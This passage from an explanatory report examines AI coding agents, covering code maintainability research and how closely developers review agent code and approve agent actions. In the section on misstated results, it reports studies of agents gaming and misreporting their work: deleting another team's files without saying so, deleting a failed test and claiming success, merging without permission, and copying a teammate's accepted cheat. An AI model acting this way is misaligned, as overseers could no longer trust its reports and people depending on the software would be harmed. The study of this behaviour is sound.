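A team in this position can slow its agents down or read less of their code. The 69% figure doesn't show which is better, and developers who agree with the statement may still review code. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes, which is a sensible use of limited time.

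Willison quotes three members of the Claude Code team, who call the question of whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy". They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would catch it. Claude reviews and fixes most of their changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but their question would also suit a cautious team that uses no AI.

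Armin Ronacher, who wrote in 2025 that he still reviewed every line, points out a drawback of going faster. Before agents, a developer who wanted to change a colleague's code usually had to read it and ask questions. Ronacher grants that much of this slowness was waste, but says some of it gave colleagues a shared understanding of the system. Automated checks can replace a reviewer's search for bugs without building that understanding.

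### Rewriting code instead of maintaining it

If agents can write code with little effort, a team may not need to keep old code in good condition, because agents can rewrite it. One example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Willison reports that the change added more than a million lines and that most of the tests were passing within days.

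Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests instead of checking the new code line by line. The tests contained a million checks and worked whatever language Bun was written in. Agents also criticised each other's code, while Sumner read their output for signs of trouble and had Claude correct the process producing the code. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed". This is stronger evidence than a game or an internal product, because many developers depend on Claude Code for their work.

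Mitchell Hashimoto concluded from Bun that programming languages are now expendable. StrongDM has gone further and released a program called Attractor as three documents with no code. Anyone who wants the program gives the documents to their own agent, which writes the code.

Bun was unusually well suited to a rewrite because its tests already described in great detail what it should do. The online shop's payment service may have no test for the bank's limit of five requests a minute. If only one employee knows about that limit, an agent can easily rewrite the service in a way that exceeds it. Cheap rewriting therefore helps least with poorly documented legacy code, where developers trust agents least. Rewriting also isn't always cheap, and the Bun translation would have cost an ordinary customer about $165,000.

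The developer James Shore, also quoted by Willison, makes a more general objection. A team that writes twice as much code has to halve the maintenance cost per line to keep its total maintenance cost from rising. If the cost per line stays the same, the total doubles, and if the cost per line also doubles, the total quadruples. Supporters of handover reply that agents do the maintenance too. In Lopopolo's project, people can review most of the agents' clean-up changes in under a minute.

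### The comparison with compilers

Supporters of handing over whole tasks can argue that programmers will stop reading source code, just as they stopped reading compiler output long ago. On this view, people will describe what they want in ordinary language, agents will write the code, and only specialists will read it.

The comparison has a serious weakness. A compiler follows the fixed rules of a programming language, while an agent has to interpret a request that may mean several things. If the source code says to repeat a step three times and the compiled program repeats it four times, the compiler has a bug. But telling an agent to "stop after three attempts" doesn't settle whether a lost reply counts as a failed payment. Two agents could decide this differently without either breaking the instruction.

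A programmer who never looks at machine instructions can still read the source code, which states exactly what the program should do, but a developer who doesn't read an agent's code may have nothing more exact than the request. A compiler also stops with an error when it can't interpret a line, whereas an agent may guess. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

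Spawn's developers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to apply the fixes from a security review, and it badly misinterpreted the request. It disabled every feature and left a note to turn them back on once the fixes were done, which made the game more secure but unusable.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that programmers have always had to interpret vague requests, and that the managers who made those requests rarely read the code. A team can also make a request more exact with scenarios and automated rules, which don't have to settle every detail. Lopopolo's team, for example, requires agents to check the format of incoming data but lets them choose how. When Steinberger is unsure what a change will involve, he asks the agent for a few options first. When Spawn stopped working, people could tell without reading the code.

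This argument works well for tasks where people can say what a correct result would be, but it is weaker for design. A developer whom Willison quoted in April 2026 observed that an implementation has a right answer, at least locally, because the code compiles and the tests pass, but a design doesn't. The argument also doesn't help with decisions that nobody realised they were making, such as what a lost reply means.

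The reply also partly supports developers who keep control, because if a good result depends on a precise specification, somebody has to write it. Laurie Voss, another developer on Willison's blog, expects that finding out what people want and defining it precisely will become most of the work. A developer who does that before every task is still doing much of the design, even if an agent writes the code.

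### What both sides already do

The two sides overlap in practice, because developers who keep tight control of production code often let agents run freely on prototypes. Besides the developer who let an agent "run wild" on a demo, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one who gave agents "unrestricted" autonomy on prototypes. A prototype usually has few connections to older code, and developers can discard it if it fails. By contrast, one interviewee sometimes reviewed agents' changes to an existing codebase "more stringently than if it was a person" who had written them.

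Supporters of handing over whole tasks also take more care when more is at stake. Willison, who doubts the value of reading every line, spent almost a week with a colleague reviewing security fixes for Datasette, his open-source data tool. For most of the problems, one of them created a test that exposed the problem and the other made the fix, so that two people had looked at each one. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wants Claude's production code to meet a stricter standard than code written by people, though the safeguards he lists are mostly automated.

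Most of these developers could therefore agree that a demo needs little checking and a payment service needs a lot. StrongDM is the clearest exception, because it bans human review even for security software. For software like that, both sides want thorough checks but disagree about whether a person has to read the code.

### Where they disagree

The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison quotes, thinks each side is right about the danger it sees. A team that waits may lose to faster competitors, while a team that ships code faster than anyone can read it may end up with a system nobody understands. Majors adds that no natural feedback loop connects the two groups, who often work on the same team.

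One factual question that divides the two groups is whether agents' code is still worse than people's in ways that tests don't reveal. If it is, a team that doesn't read its code may save time for a year and then find that changes take longer and longer. Accounts of projects that were only a few months old can't rule this out.

The two sides also disagree about whether human review catches the important problems. The argument for review is strongest when the reviewer knows the system and has time to think, and weakest when the reviewer is tired and has 40 changes to approve. Which side is right depends on which situation is closer to how developers actually review agents' work.

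Professional identity may explain some of the caution. If developers insist on approving code because they see the software as their own, evidence that agents write good code won't change their minds. Developers can also have personal or commercial reasons to favour handing over tasks. Steinberger finds alternating between fast building and cleaning up "far more fun", and several of the other enthusiasts work for companies that sell AI.

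Finally, the two sides disagree about what developers will do as agents improve. Those who hand over whole tasks often say that a particular model made it possible. For McCarthy it was an update to Claude 3.5 in October 2024, and for Sansbury it was Claude Fable 5 in 2026. If other developers are mainly waiting for agents to become reliable enough, they should follow as the models improve. If they care more about accountability, understanding or identity, many will keep control even when they trust the code.

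## Is code written by agents still harder to maintain?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that code written by agents is still harder to maintain, though by less than many complaints imply. Agents working alone still produce code that gets more tangled with each addition, and merged agent code seems to need more bug fixes than human code. The most detailed measurements stop at models from the first half of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Only the tests for cheating cover the strongest agents of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

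Researchers can't directly measure how maintainable code is when an agent finishes writing it, because the work of maintaining it comes later. They look instead at signs such as how the code is structured, how often someone has to repair it and whether the project's maintainers would accept it.

### Agents that keep extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent writes a code search program that at first only has to search Python files. Later stages add two more languages, then a new kind of search pattern, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into the search itself will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth.

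At each stage the agent gets the new request and its own code from the stage before. It doesn't see the tests or the earlier conversation, and nobody cleans up the code between stages. This is much like a team giving an agent every task on a product and never looking at the code.

The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. They calculate it from each function's cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the function and goes up with every "if" or loop:

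```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ÷ mass of all functions
```

Suppose the online shop's payment service has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and four functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 3. The big function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and each small one has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12. Erosion is 120 ÷ 168, or about 71%. If a developer split the big function into three simple ones, erosion would fall to zero, which overstates the improvement. The measure is best for comparing many programs, as the researchers do, and is of little use for judging any one of them.

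They compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. These are some of the averages:

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages where every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 34% | 19% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 50% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 32% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid sloppy code | 21% | 21% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 43% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% | 8.2% |

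No agent got through all the stages of any problem. The pass rates understate how well the agents did, because each stage repeats all the earlier tests and one old mistake can fail every later stage. When only the new tests at each stage are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. The researchers had also excluded problems that the best agents could solve in one go.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts as they worked through a problem, compared with 53% of the open-source projects. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would have written one helper function.

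The comparison with people is rougher than the one between models. Nobody gave human programmers the same 36 problems. The open-source projects were mostly mature, while the agents started from nothing, and a new program probably has more room to get worse. Orlanski and colleagues also report that agents' code erodes five times faster per step than the projects' code, but a step for an agent is one stage, while a step for a project is the gap between two commits picked at random from its history, which could be any size.

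The table gives two better reasons for caution about the claim that agents write bad code. First, the degree of decay varies between agents: OpenAI's models improved a great deal in a short time, while Anthropic's got slightly worse on both measures. Second, a prompt listing habits to avoid brought GPT-5.5's verbosity to about the human level and its erosion below the human level. Putting preferences into an agent's standing instructions, as some of the developers observed by Huang and colleagues did, apparently helps.

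GPT-5.5 passed fewer stages with the prompt than without it, although the figure without it comes from the model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop. Across the models tested, prompts made the agent's initial code cleaner, but the code then typically got worse at much the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish.

### What happens to agents' code after a merge

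Code in real projects has usually had some human attention, so it should be easier to maintain than code from agents working alone. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they recorded whether anyone changed or removed it, and why.

Overall, agents' lines were about as likely to be changed as human lines, but they were changed to correct something at a 49% higher rate, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. An automatic scanner also gave 51% more high-severity security warnings per line for agents' code than for human code, though such scanners give false alarms.

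These differences may be understated because the researchers identified agents' work by signatures on the commits, so code that a developer had copied from a chatbot counted as human-written.

People also make some of the extra repairs. When the share of agent-written code in a project was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit the next month would be a correction were about 9% higher. Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written code in these projects, which partly supports the argument that agents will do the maintenance themselves.

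Xia and Miller found that projects varied enormously in how quickly people or agents had to change agents' code, relative to human code. Of the six project characteristics they tested as explanations, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically clear link. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges went with about a 6% increase in this relative speed. This gives some support to developers who insist on review. But projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, and all six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation.

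### Why studies of merged code disagree

Other studies of similar code disagree about whether it lasts longer than human code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, each of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

In nearly every analysis of agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, the agents' code stayed unchanged at least as long as human code. For Devin, which the researchers class as fully autonomous, the result depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed Devin's lines being changed sooner than human lines. Only three did after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.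 A team that deletes a 5,000-line file has made one decision, and counting it as 5,000 can make a chance difference look real.

They also re-ran the design of Xia and Miller on their own data. They too found no clear difference in how soon lines changed, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how they sorted the commits into bug fixes and other work. Sorting by keywords agreed poorly with human judgment, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as the agreement between two people. Xia and Miller used keywords and similar rules first, and a language model for unclear cases. One of them checked 100 commits by hand and found agreement of 0.94, which is reassuring, but the higher rate of corrections needs confirming before anyone relies on it heavily.

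How long code survives unchanged is a questionable measure of its quality. The duplicate bank function in the online shop would survive for months because nobody knew it was there, yet every line of it would count in the agent's favour. Developers also leave code alone when they are afraid to change it, and that code may be in worse shape than code they keep improving.

### Results from the agents of 2025

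The most favourable evidence for agents comes from reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five agents and from people between December 2024 and July 2025. Reverts followed within 90 days for 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of OpenAI Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to distinguish. The study looked for commits described as reverts that touched the file each pull request had changed most, so it may also have counted reverts of other changes to that file.

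Kraishan also found that none of the five agents caused more follow-up work per line than people did, and offers two explanations. Agents may write cautious, conventional code, or developers may give them small, well-specified jobs. If the second explanation is right, the good results are largely due to developers keeping control, and wouldn't show what happens if developers stop.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied companies that adopted Cursor's agent and found that they merged more code with no significant rise in reverts. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, gives two figures for the increase, 39% more pull requests and over 25% more weekly merges. The study compared 24 organisations with only 8 others, so it could have missed a modest rise in reverts.

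Reverts also reflect only failures that somebody notices soon and attributes to a particular change. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He and colleagues (2025) looked for slower damage in 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary, the projects sped up for a while, but their code showed a lasting rise in complexity and drew more automatic warnings, which eventually slowed them down. Sarkar's companies and these projects could both be typical, because a team can revert nothing and still find a year later that its work takes longer.

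Neither study provides much evidence about the agents of late 2026. Xia and Miller's work has partly replaced both studies, since its data run to May 2026, but it averages over a year in which the models changed several times.

#### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Passing the tests is easier than getting code accepted by the people who maintain a project. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

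The maintainers would have merged about half of the patches that passed, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. They also reviewed human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Each model's acceptance rate is divided by that 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time scores 50%.

Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, so relying on tests alone is risky, at least with tests of this quality.

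The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so the complaint was already becoming less true. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. It also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The patches were small, since the human solutions averaged about 17 lines, and OpenAI has stopped using this benchmark to evaluate its models. The general finding still holds that a test score overstates how much of an agent's work is ready to merge, but the figure of one half describes agents as they were in 2025.

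#### When another developer takes over

The most direct test of maintainability is to ask someone else to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes such an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Others were then randomly assigned one of the resulting versions to develop further without AI. The researchers found no consistent advantage or disadvantage in taking over code that AI had helped to write.

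The experiment is well designed, but it tested a way of working that is now dated, in which participants used AI assistants while writing the code themselves. Adding a single feature also doesn't give duplicated code time to build up. The researchers named bloated code and cognitive debt as risks for others to examine.

The newer experiments by Patel, Pan and their colleagues, which gave different answers, had agents take over the code. That design suits a future in which agents do the maintenance. *Echoes of AI* is still more relevant to a developer who expects to fix the payment service personally, and repeating it with code from a current agent would be more useful than another benchmark.

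### How often agents misstate their results

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said they often saw agents falsely claim to have finished. An agent that does this may have made a mistake, or it may have cheated by making the work appear to succeed without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents using the newest models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

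GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, the figure was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates vary too much between models to support a general claim that agents cheat. A developer who has used one of the worst models may be right to distrust it but wrong to extend that distrust to the model a colleague uses.

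Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to bring out cheating, so its rates may not carry over to everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, using a language model as the judge. In a public collection of sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In one example, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work, for instance by merging a change without permission, appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions. Among sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, the figures were 0.1% for overstated success and zero for weakened checks.

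These rates are more consistent with the survey than they look. A developer with 20 sessions a week would meet a severe case of overselling about every three weeks at the public rate, and about once a year at Transluce's. Milder cases would add to this, and so would honest mistakes, which neither Gray Swan nor Zhang set out to count. An agent that mistakes a lost reply from the bank for a failed payment has not cheated, but its report that the retry limit works is still wrong. The low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore removes one reason to check its work, but honest mistakes are a bigger reason, and they remain.

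Cheating also depends on the task and on what the agent has been told. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, tested models on finding hidden text in computer systems while following set rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 11.4% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and that most models would not admit it when asked. The institute does not use "cheating" to imply an intent to deceive, but it warns that the behavior could mislead users where success is hard to verify.

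In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models, with results that matter for teams whose agents check each other's work. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. These results make StrongDM's practice of keeping its test scenarios outside the codebase look sensible. Teams should probably also delete rejected shortcuts so that other agents don't find them.

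### Which complaints still describe the best agents

The complaint with the best recent support is that agents let a codebase decay as they add to it. In experiments by Orlanski and colleagues, duplicated structure grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the other wasteful patterns barely increased. This matches developers' complaint that agents write functions the codebase already has.

There is also good evidence that agents struggle with unstated requirements. The best models met the core requirements, which the request spelled out or showed, in about two-thirds of the stages. They did far worse once the tests included cases they had to infer. Better models may infer more of these cases.

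The claim that most agent code soon has to be thrown away was never well supported, even for the agents of 2025. Complaints about poor style and ignored conventions seem to apply mainly to older models, or to models that haven't been told the conventions. Outright cheating has become rare in the best models but remains common in others. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey complained about unrequested changes, but in Goel and colleagues' measurements, agents did about as well as people at avoiding them. Developers may be reacting to the occasional bad case, or using worse models than those tested.

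We can only guess whether the decay continues in GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Erosion fell by a third between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, and another improvement of that size would bring OpenAI's models to about the level of the open-source projects without any special prompt. Claude's results up to Opus 4.7 give no similar reason to expect improvement.

If decay is the main problem left, reading every diff is a poor way to deal with it. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and a reviewer could have found each addition acceptable. Someone has to look at the whole program occasionally and decide whether it needs reorganising. Steinberger regularly makes time for that, while a developer who approves every line may never do it.

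## Do developers check agents as closely as they say?

Developers do check the code that agents write, but often less thoroughly than "I review everything" suggests. Many pay even less attention to the actions an agent takes along the way, such as running commands. Developers who keep control to protect quality, or because they are accountable for the result, ought to check thoroughly, and most closely where a mistake would do the most harm.

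### What researchers have seen developers do

All 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched at work kept control in some way. Nine reviewed every change the agent made, then either told the agent what to fix or fixed it by hand. They could keep up partly because they typically asked for only a step or two per prompt.

Another three let the agent work out how to write the code and did not necessarily read it, though they watched what it did. Two of them refused to let it install extra packages, and the third dealt with a fault in the agent's code using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that it can be inspected. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing code fitted together.

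All five developers working on production software reviewed every change. The three who did not necessarily read the code were building a login system for an open-source project or doing exploratory work. Developers may check more when the stakes are higher, but these three were also working outside their own field, where they would have learned less from reading the code, and that could explain the difference instead.

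The developers also knew they were being watched, because they were thinking aloud on a recorded video call. That would make them less likely to approve a diff without reading it, so nine out of 13 is probably an overestimate of how many review everything on an ordinary day.

Records of ordinary work avoid this problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The longer reviews could partly reflect longer queues, but reviewers would not have asked for revisions if they were approving everything unread. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion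 over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026), a study of 669 developers in 103 projects, found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Some people in those projects may have used agents that left no trace in the records, which would hide part of any effect. Developers in the projects with agents did test more consistently than before.

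Time spent on a review is also an imperfect sign of care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 people reviewing code that was either labelled as the work of a language model or left unlabelled. People took longer over the labelled code but didn't examine it more thoroughly. Reviewers who say they are stricter with AI-written code may therefore put more effort into it without checking it any more closely.

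### Four shortcuts

The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and the few who did only skimmed it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a job taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the jobs were small and finished quickly. A year later, 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers may watch more now that agents do longer jobs, or some may count an occasional glance as watching.

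Most of the interviewees' checking came after the agent had finished, and they had found four ways to shorten it.

Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between", one said. A plan is much shorter than the code, and the developer has often helped to write it, but it only describes what the agent was supposed to do. A plan for the online shop's retry limit might include asking the bank whether the first payment went through before trying again, and the code might leave that step out. An agent's explanation afterwards doesn't prove that it followed the plan either. One interviewee estimated that about 10% of the reasons an agent gave for its actions were wrong, and said that it sounded just as confident about those.

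Developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One interviewee had the agent run the tests and show the results because that was easier than going through the code. Another argued that people could ignore the code completely if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet, and developers often let the agent write the tests too. If the agent treats a lost reply from the bank as a failed payment, it may well write a test that expects a second charge, and that test will pass.

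Many also skimmed. Before submitting code, one developer looked at the first line of each function, which gives its name and inputs, and asked the agent about any function that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were there and properly connected. Skimming is a good way to spot missing or unnecessary parts, but it would probably not have caught the payment function that reported a bank outage as a declined card, because the mistake was in the function's last line.

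Developers trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One who had never used a library said they usually had to trust the model's output about how the library worked. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer could truthfully say in a survey that they read all the code, even though they might not have known Go well enough to spot mistakes. A third gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when the answers were similar, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

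Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness, though at first one of them saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. The coping view is convincing for developers who skim or rely on tests, since they can still read the code properly when a change is important. It is less convincing for developers who don't know the programming language, because they can't check the code properly.

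Newer surveys suggest that incomplete checking is still common. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored that survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies think human review is failing.

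### Approving what an agent does

Because a diff doesn't show everything an agent did, Wu and colleagues also asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, changing production settings and connecting to the internet.

| Developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
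|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of it, or less carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no incidents or concerns | 20 of 46 (43%) |

Careful code reviewers were only six percentage points less likely than other developers to approve actions loosely, and in groups this small that difference could easily be due to chance. They were also no more careful about any single type of action.

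The figures sound worse than they are because they include any developer who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For each type, between 21% and 36% of developers did so. The share was lowest for reading secrets and highest for using the internet and other outside services, which makes sense if developers care about the stakes. The researchers also point out that it is reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless action at a glance.

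A developer's report of inspecting diffs was more informative than a general claim to be careful. Developers who said they inspected diffs were less likely to let agents read secrets, access personal or confidential data, change production settings or run destructive commands. Perhaps people who like to see exactly what will change in code apply the same standard to an agent's actions.

Wu and colleagues found no clear link between letting agents work more independently and using safeguards such as restricting which files an agent can open. This held in all 110 combinations of activity and safeguard they examined. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions more loosely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so few had a routine for checking the agents' work afterwards.

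### Why people who know the risks might check less

Surprisingly, developers who knew of an incident were less careful. Of these, 103 of 147 (70%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 20 of 46 (43%) among the others, an odds ratio of about 3. The 65 developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types.

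Heavy users of agents probably hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, so the link between the two doesn't show that knowing about risks makes people careless. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76, with a margin of error from 1.32 to 5.78. But this adjustment may not fully capture heavy use, because two people who both use agents daily can differ greatly in how many agents they run and how many requests they get.

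The number of approval requests could explain much of why some developers report approving actions loosely more often than others. Suppose two developers each have the patience to read ten requests a day closely. One works on an ordinary website, gets 12 requests and approves two without reading them closely. The other works on hospital software, where the employer has set the agent to request approval for almost every action, and gets 60 requests and approves 50 that way. The second developer would report approving actions loosely "very often", despite reading as many requests closely as the first and using an agent with tighter limits. The survey didn't count requests and had no questions about allowlists, which are lists of actions that an agent may take without approval.

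Cause and effect could also run the other way. Developers who let an agent act unchecked are more likely to see something go wrong, and so to know of an incident. Or people who can recognise a bad practice may notice it in themselves and admit it, while others approve requests without checking them and don't think of it as a lapse.

Some people also tend to agree with statements and tick many boxes. They would report more incidents, more kinds of sensitive work and more loose approvals, so the three would seem connected even if they weren't. The researchers removed 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action, and the link with incidents remained. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

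None of these explanations makes the loose approvals safe. If the hospital's strict settings produce more requests than anyone can read, the developer isn't to blame, but still approves 50 requests a day without checking them properly. Requiring approval only for the riskiest actions might protect the hospital better.

### How far self-reports can err

Almost all of this evidence about approvals comes from developers' own accounts, and developers can be badly wrong about their own work. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but they thought it had made them 20% faster.

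That slowdown is an outdated measure of what AI can do. METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new participants 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

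In METR's latest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a program needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Better models now save people time on at least some tasks.

Self-reports have remained doubtful even as AI has improved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see public results for two of them, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

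Developers should know more about whether they read a diff than about how fast they would have been without AI, which they can only imagine. An error of 40 percentage points in their speed estimates therefore doesn't imply an equally large error in their reports of checking. But "carefully" and "most" are vague enough to let developers judge themselves generously. Huang and colleagues note that 75% of the developers in METR's first trial said they read every line of AI-generated code. These developers had also misjudged their own speed, so that figure deserves some caution.

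### Self-image or rationed attention

Developers may overstate their control because they like to think of themselves as careful professionals. This would explain why people who said they reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about actions, and why someone can take comfort from reading every line of code in a language they barely know. It would also explain how developers can widely accept responsibility for agents' code while many of them approve code they don't fully understand.

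The more charitable interpretation is that developers have too much to check and focus on what matters most. The developers working on production software reviewed everything, and those surveyed were more careful with secrets than with internet access. Mental load also seems to matter. Developers who found it more demanding to watch agents while doing other work, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. So were those who felt more pressure to keep up with other people. These links were weak, and the cause could run the other way, since approving code one doesn't understand could make later supervision harder.

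At least one team deliberately limits the time people spend on review. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team at Anthropic first made sure its reviews were deep and covered most changes, then began looking for the least human review time that would not increase reverts or incidents. These measures don't capture some slower damage, but a team that tracks them can notice when it has cut review too far. An individual who skims diffs may not find out what they missed until much later, if at all.

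For code, developers' need to ration their checking time seems to explain more of the evidence than their wish to see themselves as in control. Reviewers in real firms ask for more revisions after their firms adopt agents, which they would not do if they were only pretending to check. The shortcuts developers take also mostly make sense for someone who has more code than they have time to check.

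Rationing attention explains less about how developers check agents' actions. If developers were saving their attention for the greatest dangers, then on safety-critical systems they should approve fewer actions without careful checking, or they should at least add safeguards when they give agents more freedom, but the survey shows neither. Self-image isn't a good explanation either. Developers who say they keep control are usually talking about design and code, so reviewing code carefully but approving commands with little checking doesn't necessarily contradict what they say. Many may have got used to approving requests that have been harmless many times before.

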